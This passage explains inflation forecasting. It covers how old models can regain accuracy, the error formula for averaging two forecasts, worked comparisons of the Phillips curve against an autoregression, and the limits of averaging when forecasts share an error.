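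Old models can become useful again, too. In 1977 Nelson and Schwert published a model of the same type, fitted to data from 1953–1971. According to Stock and Watson, it forecast poorly in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In 1984–2004, when inflation again behaved much as it had in the 1950s and 1960s, it gave the best forecasts in 11 of 16 combinations of inflation measure and horizon. Stock and Watson still advise against relying on any model with fixed coefficients, because the inflation process could change again.

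Another alternative is to average the forecasts. If two models have RMSEs a and b and their errors have correlation ρ, the average of their forecasts has

MSE = (a² + b² + 2ρab)/4,

provided neither model is biased. Applying this to the Phillips curve and the autoregression, again with an assumed correlation of 0.8, gives an MSE relative to the autoregression of 0.85 in the first period and 1.11 in the second. The average would have beaten both models before 1984. After 1984 its MSE would have been 11% above the autoregression's, compared with 48% for the Phillips curve alone. With a correlation of 0.9, the two figures are 0.89 and 1.17, so the average is slightly worse than the Phillips curve in the first period but still limits the damage in the second.

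Averaging also keeps a model available for conditions in which it might help. Stock and Watson ask what an inflation forecaster should do on learning that unemployment will jump by two percentage points next quarter. Much of the statistical evidence suggests ignoring the news, but they suspect most practical forecasters would lower their inflation forecasts, and they suggest this may be justified. A forecaster who had dropped the Phillips curve because of its average record since 1984 would have no model for using that information.

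But averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. Goulet Coulombe uses the median of dozens of individual forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, yet after 2021 that median's RMSE for inflation one quarter ahead was 59% higher than a simple autoregression's.
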